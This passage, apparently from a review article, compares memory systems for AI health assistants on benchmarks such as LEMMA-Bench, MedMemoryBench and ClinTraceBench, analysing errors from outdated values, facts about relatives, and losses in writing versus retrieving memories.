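### Old values in hospital records

Outdated facts also cause trouble when there is no conversation to interpret. *MedCache* includes LEMMA-Bench, a test on hospital records with 188 multiple-choice questions written by people. Each question has a cutoff date, and the system may not use information from after that date. Of the questions, 82 require finding a fact, 46 require combining facts from different times, and 60 require knowledge from several medical specialties.

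One question is about a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer is 38.6 seconds, but Mem0, Zep (a graph memory) and a model that read the long record directly all gave 102.8 seconds, the result of an earlier test in the same admission. A clinician who relied on that answer might think the patient's blood was clotting dangerously slowly.

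The researchers sorted each system's errors into outdated evidence, missed evidence and invention. Outdated evidence was the largest group for seven of the eight systems, ranging from 53.6% of errors for embedding-style retrieval to 79.7% for MDAgents, which divides the work among several medical agents. The eighth, MemGPT, missed evidence more often. These shares don't show how often a system was wrong. Mem0 and ClinicalAgents, another multi-agent system, had similar shares (59.9% and 57.2%), but Mem0 got only 38.1% of the questions right and ClinicalAgents 91.5%. Mem0 therefore got about 37% of all questions wrong because of outdated evidence, and ClinicalAgents about 5%.

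The MedCache system is designed to remove old values before they reach a model. It stores each fact with its value and unit, the time of the event, the time the result became available, and the period in which the fact is valid. When a question arrives, the software finds the facts that applied at the cutoff and keeps a limited run of earlier values where the trend matters. It then groups the facts by specialty, placing some in more than one group (potassium belongs to both kidney and heart medicine). A small trained classifier picks the groups relevant to the question.

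MedCache got 93.6% of the questions right, only about four questions more than ClinicalAgents, but it read 8,700 tokens per question instead of 31,500. When the researchers removed the validity periods, accuracy on questions that combine facts from different times fell from 93.5% to 71.7%, or from 43 correct answers to 33. In a separate test, they added up to 20 old lab values and 100 irrelevant facts to each record. MedCache stayed at 70.8%, while ordinary retrieval fell from 54.2% to 20.8%. The scores in that test all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 24, so it probably had only 24 questions, and the exact figures aren't very reliable.

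In some ways, the task is much easier with hospital records than with conversations. A lab result in a hospital record comes with a time, a unit and the right patient's name. In a conversation, the software would first have to work out when "my last check-up" was, and whether the user was reading out their own result or their father's.

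## What happens as the history grows and other people's health enters it?

Over a year, a patient tells a health assistant about much more than her own health. Nora has talked about her father's amlodipine, and she might ask how to prevent flu or whether her son's rash needs a doctor. A memory system may store all of this alongside her own doses and test results. In the deployment behind MedMemoryBench, Wang and colleagues noticed that answers got worse as such memories accumulated. They call this *memory saturation*.

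### Why more memories could mean worse answers

Part of their explanation is that one patient's memories repeatedly cover the same few conditions, drugs and measurements, unlike a general collection of documents, which covers many subjects. As the entries become more alike, a search is more likely to return a repeated or outdated one instead of the right one.

Suppose Nora reports her blood pressure twice a week, and the search can't tell her $n$ reports apart. If it returns $k$ of them, the chance that the right one is included is

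$$P = \frac{k}{n} \quad (n \ge k).$$

With $k = 5$, that is 50% after five weeks and about 5% after a year. A real search does better because the reports differ in their dates and numbers. But the memory keeps growing while the number of entries the reader receives usually stays the same.

Extra sessions can also affect what the software stores. Many systems use a language model to decide which facts to keep and which to update, and Wang and colleagues argue that irrelevant sessions distort these decisions. For example, a system might treat the father's amlodipine as a change in Nora's own treatment and overwrite her lisinopril record, so that no search could find her dose.

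### Adding 200 distracting sessions

Wang and colleagues created the Mixed setting by adding about 200 sessions to each patient's history. Roughly half are general health questions, such as how to prevent seasonal flu. In the other half, the patient asks on behalf of a parent, spouse or child, each with their own illnesses, medicines and recent changes. (The paper is inconsistent about the number of health topics, given as 38 and 98, and the number of relatives, given as two to four and five.) The software inserted these sessions at random points. About two-thirds of the resulting history is not about the patient's own care.

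The table shows average accuracy across all six question types with GPT-5.1. The last three columns show the change in percentage points on the recall questions when the distracting sessions were present.

| Memory system | Efficient (%) | Mixed (%) | Exact facts | Dates | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 44.84 | 29.27 | −25.5 | −0.5 | −24.0 |
| LightMem | 40.33 | 27.31 | −25.3 | −12.3 | −21.0 |
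| Dialogue in context, up to 128,000 tokens | 51.58 | 38.75 | −12.5 | −2.0 | −10.9 |
| Letta | 51.21 | 41.55 | −18.5 | −17.7 | −16.5 |
| MIRIX | 40.12 | 30.70 | −7.5 | −14.5 | +1.5 |
| MemRL | 46.37 | 37.45 | −15.0 | −9.5 | −5.0 |
| MemOS | 48.16 | 40.98 | −9.5 | −2.5 | −8.0 |
| BM25 | 34.70 | 28.86 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 33.69 | 28.96 | −3.5 | +4.3 | +7.0 |
| Mem0 | 39.20 | 35.83 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +6.5 |
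| GraphRAG | 33.65 | 32.03 | +5.5 | +14.3 | −2.4 |
| Embedding retrieval | 42.15 | 40.78 | +3.5 | −1.8 | +10.0 |
| REMem | 33.93 | 32.78 | −2.5 | +0.5 | +6.0 |

Every average fell, although the drops for GraphRAG and REMem were within the variation between repeated runs. A-Mem's average fell the most, from ahead of embedding retrieval in the Efficient setting to more than 11 points behind it in the Mixed setting. Letta still had the highest average, but embedding retrieval, one of the simplest methods, was less than a point behind.

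The model that read the dialogue directly may have done worse because it never received the facts it needed. Its 128,000-token context window holds only about 12 sessions of average length, and when most sessions are about something else, fewer of those 12 can be about the patient.

### Scores that rose

With the extra sessions, embedding retrieval's accuracy on current-status questions rose from 55% to 65%, and Mem0's rose from 53.5% to 60%. Averaged over the three recall types, five of the 13 systems did better in the Mixed setting: embedding retrieval, Mem0, GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2 and REMem. Their overall averages still fell because they did worse on the reasoning questions. All 13 systems got worse at giving advice that respects the patient's constraints, and 12 got worse at connecting several facts in a chain of causes.

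Wang and colleagues don't explain the increases. Some could be due to chance, since there were only 195 status questions. Distracting passages may also have sometimes replaced outdated ones about the patient, leaving the reader with fewer conflicting values.

These results don't fit well with the idea that similar entries crowd out the right one. Embedding retrieval relies entirely on similarity, so crowding should have hurt it badly, but it lost only 1.4 points on average. It also stores the dialogue without rewriting it, while A-Mem and LightMem, which lost the most, both use a language model to write their memories. This suggests the extra sessions harmed the writing of memories more than the search for them. Mem0 is an exception, since it also rewrites conversations but lost only 3.4 points.

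A second set of Mixed scores, for Qwen3-235B, doesn't help to settle this. For all 12 memory systems and all six question types, the published score is almost exactly what one gets by applying GPT-5.1's proportional change to Qwen's Efficient score. On current status, for example, embedding retrieval scored 59.50% with Qwen in the Efficient setting, and

$$59.50 \times \frac{65.00}{55.00} = 70.32,$$

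which is the published Mixed score. The other 71 scores also match to within 0.1 points, provided that the rows for A-Mem and LightMem are swapped. Separate test runs would be extremely unlikely to produce this pattern, so the Qwen scores look like calculations from the GPT-5.1 results rather than new measurements. Only the scores for reading the dialogue directly don't follow the pattern. There, Qwen's average fell from 47.45% to 38.53%.

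### Evidence from other tests

Wang and colleagues also looked for memory saturation in LoCoMo, an older benchmark of long everyday conversations. Its questions cover single facts, combinations of facts, time and general knowledge, and some are designed to mislead. After each session, the researchers added chat about random daily-life topics, written by GPT-5.1. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 score was at least 0.5. Accuracy fell across the systems they tested, so the problem isn't limited to their own medical dialogues. This shows that extra material can lower accuracy, but not that similarity between entries is the reason.

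*MemConflict*, the test of conflicting memories, gives more direct evidence that distracting material interferes with search. When Tao and colleagues removed this material from the histories, the systems retrieved the right memories more often and gave better answers. When it was present, a search could rank memories about related people or similar attributes above the right one.

Models seem to have less trouble with similar facts once those facts are in their context. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested models on facts about drugs, including near-duplicates that differed only in the drug's target and a measured value. The models could still tell very similar facts apart when all of them fitted in the context. But the facts were short, structured statements, which are easier to read than months of conversation.

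If growing similarity causes the decline, it should be possible to see it coming. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, looked for such a warning in 805 saved copies of memory stores. The stores came from agents that carried out tasks such as simulated chores and online shopping. For a store of $n$ entries with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, the average similarity is

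$$\rho = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

Typically, $\rho$ changed no earlier than accuracy, although only seven series of copies allowed the comparison. In a second analysis, entries moved closer to their nearest neighbours about 50 updates before the first checkpoint after accuracy peaked. But the number of entries changed about as early, so similarity gave no better warning than counting entries. Similar entries could still make a search harder at any given moment, and a patient's memories may behave differently from a shopping agent's.

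Some evidence suggests that demanding input can disturb the writing step. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) joined conversations into longer and denser sessions and gave them to Mem0 and MemU, which rewrite each session into memory entries. As the sessions grew, the systems wrote smaller and less informative memories. The Mixed setting adds sessions instead of making each one longer, so this supports Wang and colleagues' explanation only indirectly.

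### Asking the same questions again

Wang and colleagues also describe saturation as poorer performance at later checkpoints. But the questions differ between checkpoints, and the later ones may be harder. After a hundred sessions, for example, there may be five doses of a drug to choose from instead of one.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking 105 early questions about exact facts and dates and asking them again after the full history. The questions came from the first three checkpoints, after 10, 20 and 30 of the patient's own sessions. The p-value below is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the longer history made no difference.

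| Memory system | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | −11.5 | 0.012 |
| Embedding retrieval | −11.4 | 0.017 |
| Mem0 | −10.5 | 0.043 |
| MedGraph | −5.7 | 0.15 |
| REMem | −3.8 | 0.39 |
| LightMem | −1.9 | 0.82 |

This is the best evidence that a longer history itself makes recall worse. Embedding retrieval, for example, answered about 12 fewer of the 105 questions correctly, even though the patient's early history hadn't changed.

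MedGraph answered about six fewer questions correctly. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't rule out a real decline, and the difference between losing six questions and losing twelve could itself be chance. LightMem's overall score changed little, but it fell 11.8 points on dates and rose 7.4 points on exact facts. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild LightMem's memory for this test because they hadn't kept the original.

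The test used Mixed histories, so both the patient's own sessions and the distracting ones accumulated between the two rounds. The test therefore can't show which did more harm.

ClinTraceBench gives a rougher measure of the effect of length. Wang, Zhao and Zhao found that accuracy was 13 to 14 points lower for the longest quarter of histories than for the shortest, and the drop was similar for all four models. But the long and short histories belong to different patients. Sicker people have more hospital visits, more test results and more complicated treatment, so their questions may be harder for reasons other than length. The amount of text Mem0 had stored seemed to matter little. Among 210 patients, its correlation with Mem0's accuracy on lab values was only −0.13.

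### Whose blood pressure is it?

Sessions about relatives take up space and can also lead the assistant to give wrong answers. If Nora asks about her blood pressure, a conversation about her father's blood pressure is close in meaning to her question, and his numbers look just like hers. Without a record of whose health each fact describes, the assistant may answer with his numbers.

Zhang and colleagues traced every piece of retrieved evidence back to its original session. They counted an entry only if it gave a health fact about a particular person other than the patient, and ignored general advice.

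| Memory system | Entries about someone else (%) | Questions with at least one such entry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| MemOS | 17.1 | 40.4 |
| Mem0 | 22.4 | 55.6 |
| REMem | 27.3 | 63.6 |
| LightMem | 21.8 | 74.1 |
| MedGraph | 0.0 | 0.1 |

LightMem's figure is 74.1% partly because it gives the reader 20 memories per question, while Mem0 and MemOS give five, so there are more chances for one to be about somebody else. A relative's fact in the evidence doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, but one appeared in 108 of the 150 wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues sampled from the five rival systems.

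In one case, a patient with diabetes says they are always tired in the afternoon and asks whether their medicine is the cause and whether to stop taking it. The correct advice is to keep taking it, because the tiredness began before the patient started the diabetes drugs and is unlikely to be a side effect.

Embedding retrieval returned two general health conversations and one about the father's blood pressure drugs, but nothing about the patient's own treatment. Three of the five memories from MemOS were about the father's blood pressure, including advice on when he could pause one of his drugs for a day. With both systems, the reader's answer discussed the father's drugs. Someone who didn't notice the mistake could think that advice was about their own diabetes medicine.

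With MedGraph, the reader received information about the patient's own medicines and correctly advised against stopping them. The evidence showed tiredness on 4 January and a new diabetes drug on 10 January. It was less clear about metformin, the patient's other diabetes drug. By 10 January, the patient had been on a new metformin regimen for about two weeks, so that change probably came before the first record of tiredness.

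### Keeping people's facts apart

MedGraph relies on labelling each fact with the person it belongs to when the software stores it. The extraction instructions tell the language model to attribute a fact to whoever has the symptom, takes the drug or was measured, regardless of who is speaking. If Nora says "My father takes amlodipine", the drug is recorded as her father's. If she says "My father's illness has been stressful, and my blood pressure has gone up", the reading is recorded as hers. The software keeps a separate chain of records for each person, so a change in her father's dose wouldn't replace Nora's, even if they took the same drug. When a question arrives, a filter limits the search to the patient's own facts.

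In conversations about other people, the model extracted 11,039 facts and wrongly assigned only nine to the patient. Keeping people's facts separate may be easier in MedMemoryBench than in real life. Each session has a header that gives its type (the patient's own care, someone else's care or general health), and the distracting sessions have no dates. If the model could see the header, it had a strong clue that a real conversation wouldn't provide. People also mix subjects within one conversation, and may say "he's on 10 mg now" without repeating who "he" is.

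Zhang and colleagues then removed the filter and left the rest of MedGraph unchanged. Facts about other people appeared in the evidence for 57.8% of questions, and average accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.6%. The 2.3-point drop was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but small given how many questions were affected. The reader apparently ignored most of the irrelevant facts. It still received a profile of the patient's own conditions and medicines with every question, which would have helped it identify drugs that belonged to someone else. Other systems may not provide such a profile.

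Labels don't help much when the software can't tell two people apart. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested a memory system on everyday facts about invented people, some of whom shared a first name. Of 1,200 requests, 223 contained an ambiguous name, and the evidence for 145 of these included a fact about the wrong person. In 94 of those cases, the search ranked the right fact first and the wrong person's lower down, so checking only the top result would have missed most of the errors. Language models given faulty evidence could repeat its errors in their answers.

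A strict filter can also remove too much. If Nora asks about her father's swollen ankles, the assistant needs to find his amlodipine in the history. Some facts about relatives also matter for the patient's own care. If Nora's father had a heart attack at 50, her own risk is higher, and a doctor would want to know about it when she asks about chest pain. MedGraph stores the heart attack under the father's name, so its filter would probably leave it out.

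## Where do the errors arise, and which memory designs reduce them?

When an assistant gets Nora's dose wrong, the software may not have stored the right dose, the search may have missed it, or the model that answers may have received it and still answered incorrectly. The fix depends on the cause, because a better search can't find a dose that isn't in memory.

The three central studies disagree about where most errors begin. Wang and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck in MedMemoryBench. Zhang and colleagues, using the same benchmark, traced most of the errors in competing systems to how those systems stored facts. Wang, Zhao and Zhao conclude from ClinTraceBench that memory systems lose information when they compress a conversation. The studies disagree partly because each team inspected different things and sorted errors differently.

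### Five kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues examined failures from A-Mem, MemOS and Letta and sorted them into five groups.

| Failure | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | about 40% | The retrieved memories didn't include a key fact |
| Wrong version | about 20% | The system retrieved a fact from the wrong time |
| Personal fact left out | about 18% | The answer ignored a constraint such as an allergy |
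| Reasoning failure | about 12% | The reader had the right evidence but reasoned badly from it |
| Broken causal chain | about 10% | The answer skipped a step between cause and effect |

They don't give the number of failures behind these shares or a breakdown by system.

Their definition of a retrieval failure requires only that a key fact was absent from the retrieved memories. If A-Mem had never stored the date of Nora's dose increase, the error would be grouped with searches that missed a stored date. The 40% therefore includes an unknown number of writing errors.

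If missing evidence causes most errors, systems that retrieve more of the needed facts should also answer more questions correctly. The benchmark's other scores allow a rough check of this. MemRL and MemOS retrieved the largest shares of the needed facts (54.5% and 52.6%) and were among the most accurate, but across all 12 memory systems, the correlation between retrieval and average accuracy is only 0.33. Letta and A-Mem account for most of the mismatch. They retrieved 28.1% and 28.5% of the needed facts, yet Letta was the most accurate memory system and A-Mem came fourth. Without these two, the correlation is 0.86.

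### Letta's core memory

Wang and colleagues credit much of Letta's lead to its core memory, which lets the reader use a fact without a search. If the retrieval score counts only what a search returns, that would explain why Letta scored so low on retrieval and so high on accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the score also counts facts in core memory.

Letta's results by question type fit this explanation. On questions that ask for advice, it scored 52.9% with GPT-5.1, while MemRL, the next-best memory system, scored 43.1%. With the distracting sessions added, Letta scored 49.5% and MemRL 32.0%. Advice questions often depend on something the patient said long ago and doesn't mention again, which is the kind of fact a core memory can keep available. On questions that connect several events in a chain of causes, Letta scored 19.2%, below A-Mem's 31.9%.

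This explanation is untested, because Wang and colleagues didn't run Letta without its core memory. Letta's model also manages its own searches and storage, which could account for some of Letta's lead. A-Mem has no core memory, so its high accuracy needs another explanation.

### Checking what the systems had stored

Zhang and colleagues could separate writing errors from search errors more directly, because they looked inside the stored memories. They sampled 40 wrong answers from each of five rival systems and 40 from MedGraph. After removing cases where the reference answer or the judge was wrong, they had 163 errors from the rivals and 25 from MedGraph. For each error, they looked for the needed fact in memory as it stood when the question came up, and chose the first description that applied:

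1. The memory didn't contain the fact.
2. The memory contained the fact without its date, its exact value or a sign that it was current.
3. The fact was hard to find, for instance inside a long entry about several other topics.
4. The search missed the fact and returned facts about other people, which had no label saying whose they were.
5. The fact was intact.

About two thirds of the other systems' errors matched one of the first four descriptions. In most of MedGraph's errors, the stored fact was intact, so the mistake happened when the system retrieved or read it.

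In descriptions 3 and 4, the fact was in memory but the search didn't find it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to how the system stored the fact, while Wang and colleagues would probably call it a retrieval failure. The clearest example is embedding retrieval, which keeps the dialogue word for word, so a fact can't be missing from its memory. Its errors can still count as storage problems if the fact is in a long chunk where it is hard to find, separated from its date or not linked to the person it describes.

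The two findings are compatible. A search may fail because the stored text is hard to search, and either better search or better storage might fix the failure.

### What was in the evidence for 150 wrong answers

In a separate sample, Zhang and colleagues read 30 wrong answers from each of the five rivals, along with the evidence the reader had received. They looked for three problems:

- In 108 cases, the evidence included a health fact about someone other than the patient.
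- In 24 cases, it contained only an outdated state or left the current one unclear. For example, LightMem missed a measurement of a patient's walking distance from 10 September, and the reader used an older one.
- In 18 cases, it lacked a safety fact that the answer depended on.

These numbers add up to 150 only by coincidence, because the evidence had two of the problems in 21 cases and none in another 21.

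Zhang and colleagues counted an error among the 108 if another person's fact appeared anywhere in the evidence, whatever the error's main cause, so such facts did not necessarily cause all 108 errors. Suppose a search returns Nora's dose record together with her father's amlodipine record, and the reader then misreads the date in Nora's record. That error would count, although the amlodipine had nothing to do with it.

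Facts about other people were also common in the evidence for questions in general. If wrong answers were no different from the rest, the five systems' overall shares would give an expected number, in samples of 30 each, of

$$30 \times (0.228 + 0.556 + 0.404 + 0.741 + 0.636) \approx 77.$$

The actual number was 108, so these facts were more common when the answer was wrong. They may have caused some of the 31 extra cases. Other cases may be difficult questions, for which a search finds less about the patient and more about other people. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues identified the facts differently in the sample and in the full test. In their more direct experiment, removing MedGraph's subject filter lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 points.

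### Losing the link between two facts

ClinTraceBench's T3 task tests whether a memory keeps the connection between two facts, using questions about whether the physician linked a finding to a diagnosis. For half of the questions, Wang, Zhao and Zhao add a sentence to the dialogue in which the physician notes that the finding is consistent with the diagnosis, so the correct answer is "yes". The remaining questions have no such sentence in the dialogue, and the correct answer is "no".

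In the main test, the researchers added the sentence after building the memories. Mem0, A-Mem, the summary and the table of events couldn't contain it, so answers based on them were almost always "no" and scored about 50%. As the researchers point out, this only shows that a memory goes out of date if nobody updates it.

A smaller test gives better evidence about how the systems write to memory, because this time the sentence was in the dialogue before they built their memories. The test covered 20 patients and 47 questions, 19 of which had the answer "yes". The table shows how many of the 19 links each reader recovered.

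| Memory | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Mem | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary of about 500 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3 wrote all of these memories. When each of the other models wrote its own Mem0 and A-Mem memories instead, the number of recovered links didn't change.

The memories they inspected usually contained the lab result but not its link to the diagnosis. In Nora's case, a system might store that she had a dry cough and that she stopped lisinopril, but not that the cough was the reason, so it couldn't explain why she stopped.

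With only 19 questions, a system that recovered one link could have a true rate as high as 26%. Even 26% would be a large loss, since readers with the full dialogue got 87% to 94% of the T3 questions right in the main test. But the test used only one, formulaic kind of sentence, which a system with different instructions might keep. MedGraph's model, for example, is instructed to record which facts caused others, but nobody has published T3 results for MedGraph.

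Search errors were less likely to be prominent in ClinTraceBench because its histories are short. Embedding search ranked the right visit in its top five for 92.6% of applicable questions.

### How far the three explanations fit together

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wang, Zhao and Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they inspected | Failures and retrieved memories | Wrong answers, evidence and stored memories | Stored memories and answers about one added sentence |
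| Systems | A-Mem, MemOS, Letta | Embedding retrieval, Mem0, MemOS, LightMem, REMem, MedGraph | Mem0, A-Mem, a summary |
| Typical history | About 100 sessions, or 300 with distractions | About 300 sessions | 10 visits |

All three studies suggest that many errors begin before the reader model starts to answer. The studies are harder to compare on whether writing memories or retrieving them is the bigger problem. MemOS is the only system that appears in both sets of MedMemoryBench failures.

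A better way to separate the two steps is to keep the stored memory fixed and vary how much of it the reader receives. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) did this with its own system, STAM, using GPT-5 as the reader and 496 MedMemoryBench questions about five patients.

| What GPT-5 received | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 stored memories (the default) | 52.9 |
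| Up to 480 stored memories | 57.4 |
| Up to 960 stored memories | 58.6 |
| All stored memories | 63.8 |
| The original dialogue, up to about 275,000 tokens | 63.2 |

Scores were about 11 points lower with 120 selected memories than with all of them. This is good evidence for Wang and colleagues' view that retrieval is a bottleneck, at least with a strong reader. The stored memories also did as well as the original dialogue, although for 329 of the questions the dialogue was too long and the researchers had to cut its oldest parts.

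On MedLoCoMo, where the whole dialogue fits in the model's context, writing the dialogue into memories also lowered the score. The model scored 42.5 F1 points with the original dialogue and 38.8 with the complete set of stored memories, a statistically significant difference. It scored 40.8 with a selection of about 4,500 words from the same memories, so supplying everything isn't always best. Writing and retrieval both lose information, and which loses more depends on the length of the history and how much each system keeps.

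### How MedGraph stores and retrieves facts

MedGraph keeps the original dialogue, a graph of extracted facts and a patient profile. After each session, a language model reads the dialogue once and lists the clinical facts in it. Each fact has one of eight types: medication, diagnosis, lab result, vital sign, symptom, safety, preference or other event. The model also records who the fact is about, when it happened and which drug, illness or test it concerns. Each fact has a one-sentence description that keeps the original numbers and units. Medications and diagnoses have a status, such as "active" or "stopped".

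Facts about the same item, person and type form a *chain*. After September, Nora's lisinopril chain would look roughly like this:

| Record | Status | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started lisinopril, 10 mg a day | Active | 10 March | 20 May |
| Dose raised from 10 mg to 20 mg | Dose changed | 20 May | 15 September |
| Lisinopril stopped because of a dry cough | Stopped | 15 September | – |

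When a new record joins a medication or diagnosis chain, the software marks the previous record as valid only until the date of the new event. It keeps the old record and links the new one to it.

Patients often repeat themselves, so the software checks whether a new fact adds anything. If the status hasn't changed and the latest record already contains every number in the new fact, ignoring dates, the software treats the fact as a repetition and updates only the date of the last mention and the number of mentions. This keeps chains short but could miss a correction. Suppose Nora said in October that her doctor had actually stopped the lisinopril because of dizziness. The drug would still be "stopped" and there would be no new number, so the graph would still give the cough as the reason, and only the original dialogue would contain the correction.

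When a question arrives, MedGraph ranks the patient's chains and separate facts by keyword search and by embedding search. It combines the two lists with a standard method called reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{1}{c + r_{\text{keyword}}(u)} + \frac{1}{c + r_{\text{embedding}}(u)},$$

where $r$ is the position of item $u$ on each list and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 60$, a common choice, a chain that comes third on both lists beats one that comes first on one list and hundredth on the other. MedGraph keeps the top eight items.

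The reader receives up to three records from each chosen chain: the one that matched the question, the one that applied at the time asked about, and the one before that. If someone asks about Nora's dose on 25 May and includes the year, the record that applies is 20 mg and the one before it is 10 mg. If the question has no date, MedGraph uses the latest record in the chain.

The reader also gets up to four facts causally linked to the matches, such as Nora's cough, and excerpts from the original dialogue around the top three matches. A question with a full date also triggers the date lookup.

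The patient profile accompanies every question, much like Letta's core memory. It lists current diagnoses, medicines and important preferences, plus every recorded safety fact. The software trims the profile to fit a limit of about 1,600 characters, but never cuts the safety facts. Letta's model manages its own core memory, whereas MedGraph uses fixed rules to fill the profile from the graph.

### MedGraph's results

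Zhang and colleagues compared the six systems on their 967 questions in two setups. In the GPT setup, GPT-6 Luna built the memories and GPT-5.1 answered the questions. In the Qwen setup, one smaller open model did both. The averages below cover all six question types, and the last three columns are for the GPT setup.

| Method | GPT average (%) | Qwen average (%) | Exact facts (%) | Current status (%) | Chains of causes (%) |
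|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGraph | 51.9 | 46.1 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 15.1 |
| Embedding retrieval | 41.4 | 35.7 | 50.5 | 42.0 | 17.2 |
| Mem0 | 40.3 | 26.4 | 47.5 | 63.0 | 9.7 |
| MemOS | 39.1 | 33.3 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 2.2 |
| LightMem | 37.1 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 3.2 |
| REMem | 23.0 | 16.3 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 2.2 |
| *MedGraph's facts, keyword search only* | 43.6 | 40.5 | 51.5 | 61.0 | 6.5 |
| *Original sessions, keyword search only* | 33.0 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 12.9 |

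MedGraph's average was more than ten points above the best rival's in both setups, and it beat that rival on nine of the ten patients. With GPT, its lead came mainly from questions about dates and questions asking for advice, while Mem0 did slightly better on current status. With Qwen, MedGraph got 69 of the 100 current-status questions right, and no rival got more than 51.

The two rows in italics help to separate writing from retrieving. Both use BM25, but one searches the original sessions and the other searches MedGraph's extracted facts. With GPT, changing what BM25 searched raised the average by 10.6 points. The rest of MedGraph's retrieval added another 8.3. The extracted facts therefore account for

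$$\frac{43.6 - 33.0}{51.9 - 33.0} \approx 56\%$$

of the total gain over the original sessions, and 74% with Qwen.

These percentages depend on using BM25, a keyword search that does badly on raw dialogue. Embedding search, which matches by meaning, also used raw dialogue, and with GPT it scored 41.4%, only 2.2 points below the keyword search of extracted facts. Extraction helps keyword search a lot, but it may help embedding search less. Zhang and colleagues could have settled this by running embedding search alone on the extracted facts, but they didn't.

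Removing the profile lowered the GPT average from 51.9% to 49.3%, a statistically significant drop. On the 204 questions about changed states, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.4%, close to the 55.4% from a keyword search of the extracted facts. On these questions, the more elaborate retrieval therefore seems to add little beyond the profile. Chains may still help choose which records go into the profile, but there was no version of MedGraph without chains to test this.

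Every system, including MedGraph, did poorly on questions that connect events in a chain of causes. MedGraph got about 14 of the 93 questions right, and embedding retrieval got 16. Keyword search got about 12 right with the original sessions but only six with the extracted facts. These numbers are small, but like the T3 result, they suggest that splitting a conversation into separate facts can lose the connections between them. MedGraph records causal links only within one session, so if Nora mentioned her cough in August and her doctor stopped the lisinopril in September, the graph would not link the two unless she mentioned the cough again.

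### Separating current facts from old ones

STAM, the system that Haghifam and colleagues built, handles changing facts by keeping two stores. ACTIVE contains facts that still apply, and HISTORY contains facts that newer ones have replaced or that no longer apply, such as a symptom that has gone away.

When new information arrives, STAM splits it into short facts and links them to existing ones, giving each link a type such as "treatment for" or "monitoring for". It then uses these links and similarity in meaning to find older memories that the new facts might affect. A language model marks which of these memories are out of date, and the software moves those to HISTORY with a reason and, where possible, a link to the replacement.

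With the typed links, the software can find effects that a similarity search would miss. Suppose Nora's doctor had planned to check her potassium every three months because she was on lisinopril. Her report that she stopped the drug because of a cough has little in common with "check potassium in October". A "monitoring for" link would lead the software to the plan, so it could check whether the plan still applies.

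Haghifam and colleagues measured this updating step separately from the answers. The table shows how often STAM and two simpler versions of it archived facts that newer facts had replaced, and how often they archived facts wrongly.

| Method | Replaced facts archived (%) | False archival (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STAM | 53.9 | 7.6 |
| Similarity search without typed links | 51.6 | 12.3 |
| Fixed rule for replacing older facts | 28.6 | 17.6 |

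The typed links mainly reduced false archiving. Even with them, STAM left almost half of the replaced facts in ACTIVE. Its search missed 28.6% of the replacements, and the updating model failed to act on another 17.5%. That model had only 1.7 billion parameters. A larger one might do better, but the researchers didn't test one.

Better updating didn't lead to clearly better answers on MedMemoryBench. Some memory systems give the reader model much more text than others, so Haghifam and colleagues also compared systems at similar text lengths, using a small Qwen model as the reader. STAM scored 37.4% and plain embedding retrieval scored 39.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. STAM tied with LightMem and was significantly better only than MemRL.

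Across four benchmarks, STAM was significantly better in six of 17 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Four of those six were on MIMIC-QA, a set of template questions the researchers made from structured hospital data. STAM scored 52.6 F1 points on MIMIC-QA, and plain retrieval scored 45.4. Structured records may suit STAM better because they already separate drugs, dates and values.

The results show that a memory system shouldn't just delete old facts. With GPT-5 as the reader, leaving out HISTORY lowered MedMemoryBench accuracy from 51.3% to 46.3%. Another test replaced the historical facts with more current ones, so that the reader still received plenty of evidence. Even then, GPT-5 answered nine of the 50 current-status questions (18%) correctly only when it had the history. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because some of these questions ask how a patient reached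 their current state.

The same study tested CUPMem, the prototype that did so well on everyday conversations in *STALE*. With GPT-5, it scored 20.4% on MedMemoryBench, the lowest of the eight memory systems. Haghifam and colleagues note that its designers built it for a different task. Its method for detecting changes in everyday life evidently needs more work before it can be used on a year of medical sessions.

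### A complete assistant with little memory testing

In *ECHO*, Külçe, Esen and colleagues (2026) built a complete health assistant that can run on a patient's own computer. It keeps structured records, such as medication schedules, in an ordinary database. Other information goes into Hindsight, an existing memory system that stores lasting facts, dated events and conclusions that several facts support. When a new fact contradicts an old conclusion, the software adds a dated revision and keeps the earlier version.

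Külçe and colleagues tested this memory with one simulated patient over one week and ten conversations. ECHO consistently recalled the patient's name, neurologist and lifestyle preferences. It also connected a tremor on 11 March with a late dose that morning. These examples are encouraging, but the study did not score memory accuracy or compare ECHO with another system. The reported 94.9% success rate is for using software tools correctly, such as logging a dose or adding an appointment.

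ECHO gradually lowers the search priority of facts that the patient doesn't repeat, which could be a problem over longer periods. Lowering the priority is reasonable for a passing headache, but Nora might mention an allergy in January and never bring it up again. A one-week test can't show whether ECHO would still find the allergy in December.

### The cost of building and using a memory

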